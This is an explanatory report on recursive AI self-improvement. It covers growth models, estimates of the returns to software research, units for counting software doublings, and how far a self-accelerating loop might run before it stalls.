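# Strategic consequences of AI self-improvement that stalls after a limited number of doublings

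## How AI could speed up its own development, and what a stall is

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of the research. AI companies already run an early version of this process. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude models write more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that its engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025.

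AI research involves choosing what to try, designing experiments, writing code, training models and interpreting results. As AI takes on more of this work, improvements in AI speed up research in two ways, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes. A more capable model can do tasks that its predecessor could not, while a more efficient one does the same tasks with less computing power, so a company can run more copies at once. Either way, the company gains research labour without hiring anyone and can use that labour to develop the next model.

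Anyone planning for such a loop needs to know how far and how fast it will go before it slows. For sixty years, people have instead argued about whether it would keep accelerating or gradually stop.

### Software and compute

AI progress comes from compute and software. Compute is the supply of chips and the calculations they perform. Software is everything else: algorithms, data, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), the tools built around a model, and ways of using compute at run time. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that each has supplied about half of recent progress.

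Adding chips requires factories, power and money, but a better algorithm can run on the chips a company already owns. The fastest version of the loop therefore goes through software alone, and analysts usually study it with compute fixed. In slower loops, more capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out.

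AI companies use compute for research in three ways. Training compute produces the model. Experimental compute tests ideas in trial runs whose results never reach a public product directly. Inference compute runs finished models, including any that do research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took 90%. They found no data on how much inference AI companies use for research. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

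A software improvement helps some of the three more than others. Suppose engineers halve the compute that a model needs to run. The same chips can then support twice as many AI researchers, but the company has no more chips for experiments, so each researcher can run only half as many. Much of the disagreement about how long the loop can last is about how much having fewer experiments per researcher slows progress.

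### From Good's explosion to the economics of ideas

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". His argument doesn't establish how large the improvements would be or how quickly they would come. Each machine might design a better successor, but each improvement could be smaller than the last or take longer to find.

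*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) is about the return on reinvested intelligence, which is how much further improvement an AI gets by using its existing abilities to improve itself. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled only every two minutes because some of the neutrons it depended on emerged late. With the same k and no delay, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

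AI research has delays of its own. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time one trip around the loop takes its "generation time". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he puts it at seconds for an AI redesigning the tools around itself, months for a better training method, and decades for a new generation of chip-making machinery.

Yudkowsky sketched an argument for each size of return:

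- In an "intelligence fizzle", each equal step in performance costs exponentially more computing, so reinvested gains soon shrink to almost nothing.
- In an "intelligence combustion", AI joins a world economy that already grows roughly exponentially, and gradually raises its growth rate.
- In an "intelligence explosion", AI does something that no human inventor could. People reinvested the proceeds of agriculture and science in almost everything except their own brains, whereas an AI can rewrite its own algorithms.

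The evidence at the time was indirect and came from human evolution, economic history and chess programs. Yudkowsky presented the size of the return as an open problem.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from economics. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. Ideas get harder to find because people find the easy ones first. AI research has already made some of its easy improvements, which can't be repeated. Tadepalli gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

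A standard growth model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, puts both sides of the dispute into one equation. Let A be the level of software and L the research labour working on it. Then

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and reflects duplicated effort. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles progress. The exponent β is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed human workforce, growth slows. But once AI does the research, labour is proportional to compute multiplied by software efficiency. Substituting L = C·A, with compute C fixed, makes the growth rate of software proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement therefore raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller.

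The ratio of the two, λ/β, is the simplest form of the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. The loop can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, provided the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate. Because acceleration depends on r, it is neither certain, as Good's "unquestionably" implies, nor impossible.

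### Three regimes, and why divergence is a poor planning question

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition more generally, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Their test adds up every path by which better software affects the discovery of further software. One path is direct, since earlier ideas make later ones easier or harder to find. Another is indirect, since more capable AI does more research. If the total elasticity is below 1, the growth rate falls as software improves. If it is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises.

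Whether successive doublings take more time, the same time or less time matters enormously in the long run, but over the first months it matters much less than the pace at which the loop starts. In figures from Davidson and Houlden, software doubled every three months before full automation of AI research (the point at which AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company), and full automation at first makes it progress eight times as fast. The first doubling then takes about 11 days. We can compare three cases, in which each later doubling takes 10% longer than the one before it, the same time, or 10% less. The 10% is arbitrary, but the pattern does not depend on it.

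| Software doublings completed | Months at the old pace | Months if fizzling | Months if steady | Months if accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 60 | 21 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 120 | 166 | 15 | 3.7 |

The regimes differ by less than a month over the first five doublings. The fizzling loop, which never diverges, completes 15 doublings in its first year, or nearly four years of software progress at the old pace of four doublings a year. A regulator or safety team that prepared only for divergence would have missed this speedup.

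In the accelerating column, by contrast, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into three and three-quarter months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this. The usual view is that the equation describes part of the growth and then stops fitting because of some obstacle. This could be the best that neural networks can do, the physical limits of silicon chips, missing training data, or some weakness in the AI that began the process. These limits could be many orders of magnitude apart, and a planner who learns that r is above 1 still won't know which comes first.

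### Automation, acceleration and infinity

Much of the public argument runs together conditions that can occur separately. Cunningham and colleagues define four terms to pull them apart.

| Term | Definition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow | Almost every technology has one |
| R&D automatability | AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Companies may still employ people, because of slow adoption or regulation |
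| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to accelerate AI progress, with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs | The acceleration may be temporary |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | Whether any real system could do it |

Full automation of AI research is close in meaning to "automatability" in this table. It does not guarantee acceleration, since progress in a fully automated laboratory still fizzles if r is below 1. Progress can also accelerate without full automation. In Tadepalli's model, the share of research tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and progress can still accelerate as long as AI gains capability and efficiency fast enough.

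Growth can also stay faster than exponential indefinitely without ever reaching infinity. In the Jones model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date, but Ord shows that this follows from treating improvement as continuous. Real improvement comes in rounds, and if every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date. Training runs and experiments do take time, so a minimum is the more realistic assumption.

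The term "software intelligence explosion" can mislead. Davidson and Houlden use it to mean accelerating progress from software while compute stays fixed, without implying that progress ever becomes infinite. This meaning is more common among forecasters, and more useful.

### Growth spurts

The regimes assume constant elasticities, but Cunningham and colleagues think the elasticities will probably change. A loop that passes the test for acceleration this year can therefore fail it next year. The researchers describe two ways this can produce a temporary growth spurt.

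A stall can arise when AI improves only some of the processes that its development depends on. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using one unit of compute, and that AI research can improve only one of them. A tenfold efficiency gain in that process cuts the total from 2 units to 1.1, and a thousandfold gain cuts it to 1.001. Total efficiency never quite doubles, however large the gain, so rapid progress ends unless AI starts to improve the other process as well.

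The other is a low ceiling on improvement. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's potential, the code's performance can double only once more.

AI will probably first improve the parts of its development where answers are easy to check. It is easy to measure whether a model runs faster, for example, but expensive to learn whether a new architecture is better at full scale. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the critic Eryk Salvaggio argues that recent gains come largely from training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and that progress on those tasks does not imply progress in the other abilities that self-improvement needs. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on unpublished research questions. They coped with the engineering but did badly at recognising when an approach had failed.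 This is a good reason to expect spurts and uneven progress, but it is weaker evidence about what happens after full automation, because it concerns models that have not reached that point.

*What Improves, Who Drives It*, a research roadmap from November 2026, states that a few good generations of AI do not imply sustained acceleration. It warns that larger gains in one generation need not shorten the next, and that the cost of validating improvements may rise as they accumulate.

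### What counts as a stall

People use the word "plateau" for three events that can lie years apart.

- Progress stops accelerating. The pace has peaked, and software is improving faster than it ever has.
- Progress stalls. A stall is the point at which software progress, after its speed-up, falls back to the pace it had before full automation, with compute fixed.
- Software reaches its effective limits, the level beyond which it cannot make AI more efficient.

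Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by an equal amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the available doublings. Progress then stops accelerating, with five-sixths of the doublings still to come. Ord expects a similar gap, but because generation times hit a floor. The growth rate then stops rising, and AI continues to improve at a very fast exponential rate for a while before it nears any ceiling. Someone told at that point that self-improvement had "plateaued" could wrongly conclude that AI had almost stopped improving.

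A loop can also stall while far from any limit. The fizzling loop in the table of doublings slows from the first day and returns to the old three-month doubling time after about 22 doublings and 26 months. Those doublings would have taken five and a half years at the old pace, and the gains from them remain after the stall.

Forecasts differ widely on where the stall comes, so it helps to compare three cases: an early stall about 15 software doublings after full automation, a middle stall after about 48, and a late stall after about 80. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled about four times a year and supplied about half of all AI progress. On those assumptions, eight software doublings equal one year of AI progress at the recent rate, so the three stalls come after the equivalent of roughly 2, 6 and 10 years of progress. After a stall, software keeps improving at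 its old pace, and any new chips add to that.

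## What counts as one doubling of AI software

The early, middle and late stalls are defined by the number of software doublings, but most published forecasts use other measures. Some give the fall in training costs, some the number of AI researchers a company could run, and some a combined total for software and chips, so two people who expect the same future can publish figures that differ by a factor of hundreds.

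### Four measures of progress

Researchers most often measure training efficiency, which rises when better algorithms or data let a company reach the same capability with less training compute. The company can then train an equally good model for less money, or a better one for the same money. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both the reduction in compute and the gain in capability.

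Effective compute is training compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Suppose a company trains a model with five times as much compute as its last one and software that is four times as efficient. Effective compute has risen 20-fold, because the old software would have needed 20 times the original compute to produce an equally good model.

Improvements in run-time efficiency let a company run more copies of a finished model on the same chips. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year. The estimate is based on the prices providers charge for open models, adjusted for better hardware.

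Davidson and Houlden count one doubling of AI software when a company can run twice as many parallel copies of the same AI on the same compute, or when it makes any other improvement equally useful to AI research. A faster or more capable AI therefore counts as some number of extra copies. On their median assumptions, doubling the number of copies raises the pace of research by 23%, while doubling the speed at which each copy thinks raises it by 41%, because extra speed, unlike extra copies, doesn't add duplicated work. One doubling of speed is then worth about 1.7 software doublings.

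The table gives recent rates. The run-time figure is the one Tadepalli cites, and the others are Davidson and Houlden's.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency, initial training only | 8–9 months | 2.5–2.8× |
| Training efficiency, with later gains included | 6 months | 4× |
| Run-time efficiency | 7 months | 3.2× |
| Software, in equivalent parallel copies | 3 months | 16× |
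| Effective compute | 3.6 months | 10× |

Software measured in parallel copies and effective compute double at nearly the same pace, but this is a coincidence, because effective compute also includes growth in the supply of chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) breaks the tenfold annual growth in effective compute into its parts. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and investment about 2.5-fold, which together make roughly fourfold growth in training compute. Better algorithms account for the rest.

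Davidson and Houlden's assumption that software supplies half of AI progress fits these rates fairly well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year. If training efficiency grows fourfold a year, software accounts for 46% of the doublings in effective compute.

### Why a better model counts for more than extra copies

Davidson and Houlden derive their 3-month doubling time from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months. That estimate leaves out gains from post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training, such as fine-tuning it and building tools around it. Davidson and Houlden shorten the doubling time to 6 months to include those gains. They then halve it because they judge each doubling of training efficiency to be worth two software doublings.

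Part of that value comes from lower running costs. A model's size grows with roughly the square root of its training compute. When training efficiency doubles, the company can build a model that would previously have taken twice the compute, and that model costs about 1.4 times less to run than its equivalent under the old software. This saving counts as half a software doubling. The other one and a half come from the model's greater capability.

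Capability is highly valuable when compute is fixed, because extra copies must share the same experiments, whereas a better researcher learns more from each one. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt similarly observes that the best human research scientist at an AI company appears to be much better than the median one at using compute for experiments.

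The size of the premium is much less certain. Davidson and Houlden cite small machine-learning experiments that put a doubling of training efficiency at about 1.7 software doublings, and studies of human productivity that put it at about 2.5. They chose 2, giving more weight to the experiments, and call such assumptions speculative. Using 1.7 would lengthen the software doubling time to 3.5 months, and using 2.5 would shorten it to 2.4 months. Most of the doublings after full automation would occur when AI researchers are more capable than any human, and neither kind of evidence covers researchers that capable.

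### Converting 15, 48 and 80 doublings

Fifteen software doublings multiply equivalent research labour by 2¹⁵, or 32,768. At three months per doubling, they equal 45 months of recent software progress. Because software accounted for half of all AI progress, the fifteen doublings before an early stall equal 22.5 months of total AI progress.

| Software doublings | Gain in equivalent research labour | Recent software progress | Total AI progress | Gain in effective compute, at 10× a year |
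|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,768× | 45 months | 1.9 years | 75× |
| 48 | about 280 trillion× | 12 years | 6 years | 1 million× |
| 80 | about 1.2 trillion trillion× | 20 years | 10 years | 10 billion× |

All of these gains come from software. The last column shows how much effective compute would have grown over the same number of years of ordinary progress, when chips also contributed.

Large multiples are sensitive to rounding. Davidson and Houlden describe effective compute as growing about tenfold a year, but they convert years of progress into doublings at four a year, which is 16-fold growth. At the 16-fold rate, 15 software doublings increase effective compute 181-fold rather than 75-fold. For 80 software doublings, the two rates give results that differ by a factor of about 110. Those 80 doublings equal ten years of progress at either rate, so years of progress are the safer unit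 for comparing forecasts.

Measuring software progress in years also has a weakness, because the amount of progress in a year depends on how fast software has been improving, which nobody knows precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold gain in training efficiency each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Public data on how much compute companies use for post-training is especially scarce.

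Suppose the tenfold guess is right, training compute grows fivefold a year, and a doubling of training efficiency is still worth two software doublings. Then 15 software doublings equal about 16 months of total AI progress. Across Epoch AI's whole range, they equal 11 to 27 months of total progress, or 16 months to seven and a half years of software progress alone. The range for total progress is narrower because much of that progress comes from compute, whose growth is easier to measure.

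### What the gains would look like in working systems

In Greenblatt's illustration, a company might get three times as many copies of its AI for every tenfold gain in effective compute, and each copy would be more capable and think 1.25 times faster. Six such gains, a million-fold increase in total, would yield roughly 1,000 times as many copies thinking four times faster.

Davidson and Houlden apply this to a company that starts with 30,000 AIs, each matching a top human expert and thinking at 30 times human speed. After a million-fold gain, it has 30 million AIs thinking at 120 times human speed. Each exceeds the top expert in capability by about three times as much as the top expert exceeds a median one.

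At a tenfold gain per year, a million-fold gain takes six years, so this also describes the middle stall. Greenblatt uses a faster rate of about 15-fold per year, at which the same gain takes about five years.

Greenblatt measures improvement in capability in two ways. The first uses rank within a profession, so moving from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 100th-best is a tenfold improvement. On this measure, each tenfold gain in effective compute brings a 20-fold improvement in rank. The second, which Greenblatt prefers, uses standard deviations of human ability, and each tenfold gain in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations. An AI that began slightly below the best human researchers would finish about six standard deviations above them, which is more than the distance from the median to the best person in a field of two million.

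The figure of 1.2 is a rough judgement. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on human exams, after an increase in effective compute of perhaps 10 to 30 times. Greenblatt's comparisons with human brain size and with the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero suggest two to six standard deviations per tenfold gain. Greenblatt calls the post more speculative than usual and offers the mix of copies, speed and capability as one option a company might choose. Capability well beyond the human range might also add little in some fields.

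At the same rates, an early stall after fifteen doublings would give about eight times as many copies, each thinking 1.5 times as fast and just over two standard deviations more capable. Davidson and Houlden's company would go from 30,000 AIs at 30 times human speed to about 240,000 at 45 times. A late stall would give nearly 60,000 times as many copies and a capability gain of about 12 standard deviations, which is far beyond what the evidence about exams or people can support.

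In Greenblatt's middle case, a thousandfold increase in copies accounts for 10 of the 48 software doublings. Fourfold faster thinking adds about three more at Davidson and Houlden's exchange rate. The other 35, nearly three-quarters of the total, must come from better thinking. A planner can measure the number of copies and their speed, but those 35 doublings depend on a guess about how many copies a more capable researcher is worth.

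### Where conversions go wrong

Mixing units can halve or double a forecast. Epoch AI's article gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. It measures software by training efficiency, so five orders of magnitude means about 17 doublings of training efficiency, which is 33 software doublings, or roughly four years of AI progress. A reader who took the figure as a 100,000-fold gain in parallel copies would count only 17 software doublings, or two years of progress, and would wrongly think the forecast progress ends near the early stall rather than well beyond it.

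Similar rates can also describe different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of how often the compute needed for a given performance halves: every 8, 6 and 7½ months. The 8-month figure is for training a model, while the 7½-month figure comes from the price of running one.

Falling prices can overstate progress in AI software because they also reflect competition between sellers and cheaper hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of competition and hardware, the researchers estimate that algorithms improved about threefold a year. A company improving its software on a fixed stock of chips would get only the threefold gain.

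Some of the fastest estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with what others have already achieved. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a given capability, and finds that it halves every two months. Catching up is easier because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Epoch AI points out that distillation cannot take a developer past the best existing model. Davidson and Houlden's doublings measure how much further a developer can get with the same compute, so a planner can infer little from a 60-fold catch-up rate about how fast the leader is achieving those doublings.

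Another common error is counting compute growth as software progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs could use about 3,000 times more compute by 2030 if the recent trend continued. This would add more than 11 doublings of effective compute without any improvement in software. A forecast that holds compute fixed must exclude these doublings.

This error is harder to spot when the historical data already contain it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that efficiency gains depend heavily on the scale of training. Much of the measured progress came from replacing an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 6-fold to 26-fold as training compute rose 30-fold. An earlier study had estimated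 a total gain of 22,000-fold over a decade, but at small scales the gain could be as little as 20-fold. Some of the apparently steady software progress may therefore have come from a few old ideas becoming more valuable as companies bought more chips. If compute were fixed, those gains would stop, and the three-month doubling time would overstate how fast research alone had been improving the software.

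The parallel-copy unit can also mislead readers into treating many weak researchers as equivalent to one strong one. Tadepalli observes that, under the standard growth model, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This is implausible, because no number of students can do a task that is too hard for all of them. A capability gain may therefore help a research programme as much as 1,000 extra copies would, even if those copies could not do all the work that the gain makes possible.

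Even real copies would speed up research much less than their number suggests, because they duplicate work and share experiments. Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumption, running 32,768 times as many copies would make software improve about 23 times faster, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

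## Estimating the returns to software research

Researchers have estimated r, the returns to software research, for several kinds of software. Most of their central estimates lie between 0.8 and 2, on both sides of the threshold of 1.

### Why the threshold is 1

The simplest form of the Jones model has one input, research labour. Davidson and Houlden add compute for experiments:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β), where R = L^α · C^(1−α)

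A is again the level of software and L research labour, but C is now compute for experiments alone. R combines labour and compute into a single research input. The exponents work as follows:

- α is the weight of cognitive labour in research, relative to experiments. Davidson and Houlden use 0.5, so doubling labour with the same compute raises R by 41%.
- λ reflects duplicated effort. At their value of 0.6, doubling R raises the pace of progress by 52%.
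- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At their value of 0.25, each doubling of software cuts the pace by 16% unless research input grows.

After full automation, each doubling of software also doubles research labour. The extra labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(αλ), an increase of 23%, but new ideas also become harder to find, which cuts the pace by 16%. The net effect is a 3.5% faster pace, so the next doubling takes slightly less time. If β were 0.5, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas would cut the pace by 29%, and each doubling would take 15% longer than the one before.

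The two effects cancel when αλ equals β, so the threshold for r = αλ/β is 1. Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p = αλ is the parallel-labour exponent. Whether doublings get shorter or longer depends only on r, but p affects how quickly their length changes.

The table shows this for p = 0.3 and a first doubling of about 11 days, with r held constant.

| r | Change in length from one doubling to the next | Length of the 11th doubling |
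|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% longer | 46 days |
| 1.0 | None | 11 days |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 8 days |
| 2.4 | 11% shorter | 3.4 days |

With r at 0.6, the doubling time is back to three months after 15 doublings, which is the early stall.

The same threshold follows from the definition of r as the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose labour is the only input and nobody duplicates work. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes software four times better, which makes the AI workforce four times larger. The next doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in half the time. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows by only 41% while the work doubles, so the next doubling takes 41% longer.

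### How researchers measure r

No company has yet automated all of its AI research, so the estimates come from periods when people did the work. If software and research input both grow at steady exponential rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of the input. For example, if software doubles three times while the number of researchers doubles twice, r is 1.5.

Steady growth allows an estimate of this ratio but makes λ and β impossible to separate. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found an extreme case in US productivity data. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that 67 years of data were worth about three independent observations for this purpose. A forecaster who needs p as well as r must therefore get p from another source.

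Even the ratio can mislead if growth is unsteady. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, became about 55% more efficient each year, while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23% a year. The ratio of these rates is 2.4, but when Erdil and colleagues fitted the full growth model to the same history, they got 0.83.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) repeated the exercise for computer vision and reinforcement learning and extended it to language models. The table combines the two sets of estimates. The range for chess is a 95% interval that Tadepalli calculated from the published standard error, and the others are 90% intervals.

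| Field | Central r | Range | Measure of software | Measure of research input | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Compute needed for a given playing strength | Tests run per day | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Speed of solving optimisation problems | Authors of papers | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Training compute for a given accuracy | Papers published | Ho and Whitfill |
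| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Training compute for a given accuracy | Authors of papers | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Amount of experience needed to learn a task | Authors of papers | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Training compute for a given performance | Papers published | Ho and Whitfill |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Speed of solving logic problems | Authors of papers | Erdil and colleagues |

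All but one of these central estimates are above 1. The exception is chess, which has by far the best data. The chess estimate is based on 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024 and a daily count of tests. Erdil and colleagues converted each gain in playing strength into the increase in computing speed that would have produced it. They also found statistical evidence that more testing led to faster progress, although developers may have tested more when they expected improvements. For these reasons, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the chess estimate the most weight, and treats it as weak evidence against a runaway loop.

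For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of software progress, so they couldn't test whether the model fits. In computer vision, the compute needed to recognise images with a given accuracy halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, efficiency doubled every 11 months from 2015 to 2019. They began with an almost uninformative range for r, from 0.03 to 37, and narrowed it for each field using that rate and the growth in the number of authors.

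The highest estimate, an r of 3.5 for SAT solvers, has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues derived its two-year doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a statement in one paper's abstract that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. The estimate does not justify inferring that AI research has the same r.

### Problems with the inputs and outputs

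The estimate for language models looks most relevant to self-improving AI, and its whole range lies above 1. However, it uses papers about language processing as a proxy for all the research that improved language models, which leaves out contributions from other fields. Ho and Whitfill point out that the transformer's "residual connections", shortcuts between layers of a network, owe much to work on computer vision.

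Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute spending about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, assuming that its share of research spending reflects its contribution. Combined research input then doubled about 1.7 times a year, while training efficiency doubled about 1.6 times. Dividing the efficiency doublings by the input doublings gives an r of 0.96, about half the estimate from paper counts and just below the threshold.

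This measure has the opposite gap, because it leaves out academics and other companies whose ideas OpenAI used. Research outside the leading companies has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the growth of the input and raise r. Changing the input measure is therefore enough to move the estimate for language models across the threshold.

The output measures are also imperfect. The condition r > 1 applies to how much research AI can do with a fixed amount of compute, but all the estimates except those for chess and the two kinds of solver measure how efficiently a system learns. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is not an exact match. A given r for training efficiency could correspond to a lower r for the efficiency of running AI, or to a higher r if better training also makes AI a better researcher.

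The Jones model may also not apply when research labour grows by several orders of magnitude in a few years. Economists developed it for whole economies, where researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. As Ho and Whitfill observe, it sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so in the model a large enough workforce could produce any amount of progress almost at once. But experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The estimates of r are therefore more useful for judging the direction of change after full automation than for predicting very rapid growth.

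Despite these problems, the estimates have shaped much of the debate. In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson divided software progress by research input in several fields, got estimates from about 1 to 4, and argued that a software intelligence explosion was plausible. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, uses an r of 1.25 for software, with about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in β.

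The most prominent recent paper to use such estimates is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. It cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r, and calculates that if r stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The paper calls the evidence limited, and its calculation excludes falling returns and scarce compute, two of the main reasons to expect a stall.

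### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five adjustments

A forecast depends on the value r would have on the day AI research becomes fully automated, with compute fixed. To estimate this value, Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and make five adjustments.

| Adjustment | r afterwards | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 | Measured progress in computer vision |
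| More capable models | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Improvements after initial training | 4 | Judgement |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 | Judgement |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 | Two measurements of progress in computer vision |
| Easy improvements used up before full automation | 1.2 | An assumed distance to the limits of software |

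**More capable models (1.4 to 2.8).** The estimate for computer vision counts doublings of training efficiency, and Davidson and Houlden again convert each one into two software doublings. Some evidence supports this adjustment, but the final r is sensitive to the exact figure. Using 1.7 instead of 2, based on machine-learning experiments, would lower r to 1.0, while using 2.5, based on studies of human productivity, would raise it to 1.5.

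Davidson and Houlden raise their estimate from 2.8 to 4 by adding 45% for post-training, which covers improvements made after a model's initial training. OpenAI used post-training to develop o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Davidson and Houlden give no data for the 45%, and they suspect that these gains might run out unless the underlying model also improves.

Past researchers had more compute for experiments each year, so some of the progress attributed to them came from running more experiments. This is a reason to expect a lower r once compute is fixed. But the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the leading training runs, which also grew, so companies could not run many more such experiments than before. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter, from 4 to 3.

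This judgement makes a large difference in their own growth model, which gives labour and compute equal weight. If useful experiments had become more plentiful at the same rate as researchers, half of the measured progress would have come from compute, and r should fall from 4 to 2. If useful experiments had not become more plentiful at all, r would need no correction. A value of 3 is halfway between these. Carrying 2 and 4 through the remaining adjustments gives a final r of about 0.8 and 1.6 respectively.

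The estimate of r falls from 3 to 1.7 if the scale of hardware stops growing. As companies bought more chips, researchers could look for algorithms that worked only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. Fixed hardware removes that opportunity. To estimate the effect, Davidson and Houlden compare Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for computer vision with an OpenAI estimate of 16 months, which tracked a fixed level of performance, and multiply r by 9/16. This is the best-supported of the reductions, although it assumes that hardware scale explains the whole difference between the two figures and that language models behave like image classifiers.

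**Easy improvements used up (1.7 to 1.2).** Most fields have a lower r than software, and Davidson and Houlden expect AI research to become more like them. They estimate that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its effective limits and assume that r declines evenly, by 0.17 per order of magnitude. Three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030 would then lower r by about 0.5. Both the distance and the even decline are guesses. The reduction also depends on how much progress comes before full automation, so if AI can do all the research sooner than expected, r might be higher when full automation begins.

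The upward adjustments multiply r by nearly three, and the downward ones divide it by a little more than three. The final figure is close to the original 1.4 because these large, uncertain corrections happen to cancel, so the match does not confirm either number.

Davidson and Houlden allow for this by using a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with equal probability for equal proportional changes. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, which is why they say progress will probably accelerate at first. The 58% follows from their central guess of 1.2 and from extending the range threefold in each direction. If their central guess had been 1, the probability would have been 50%.

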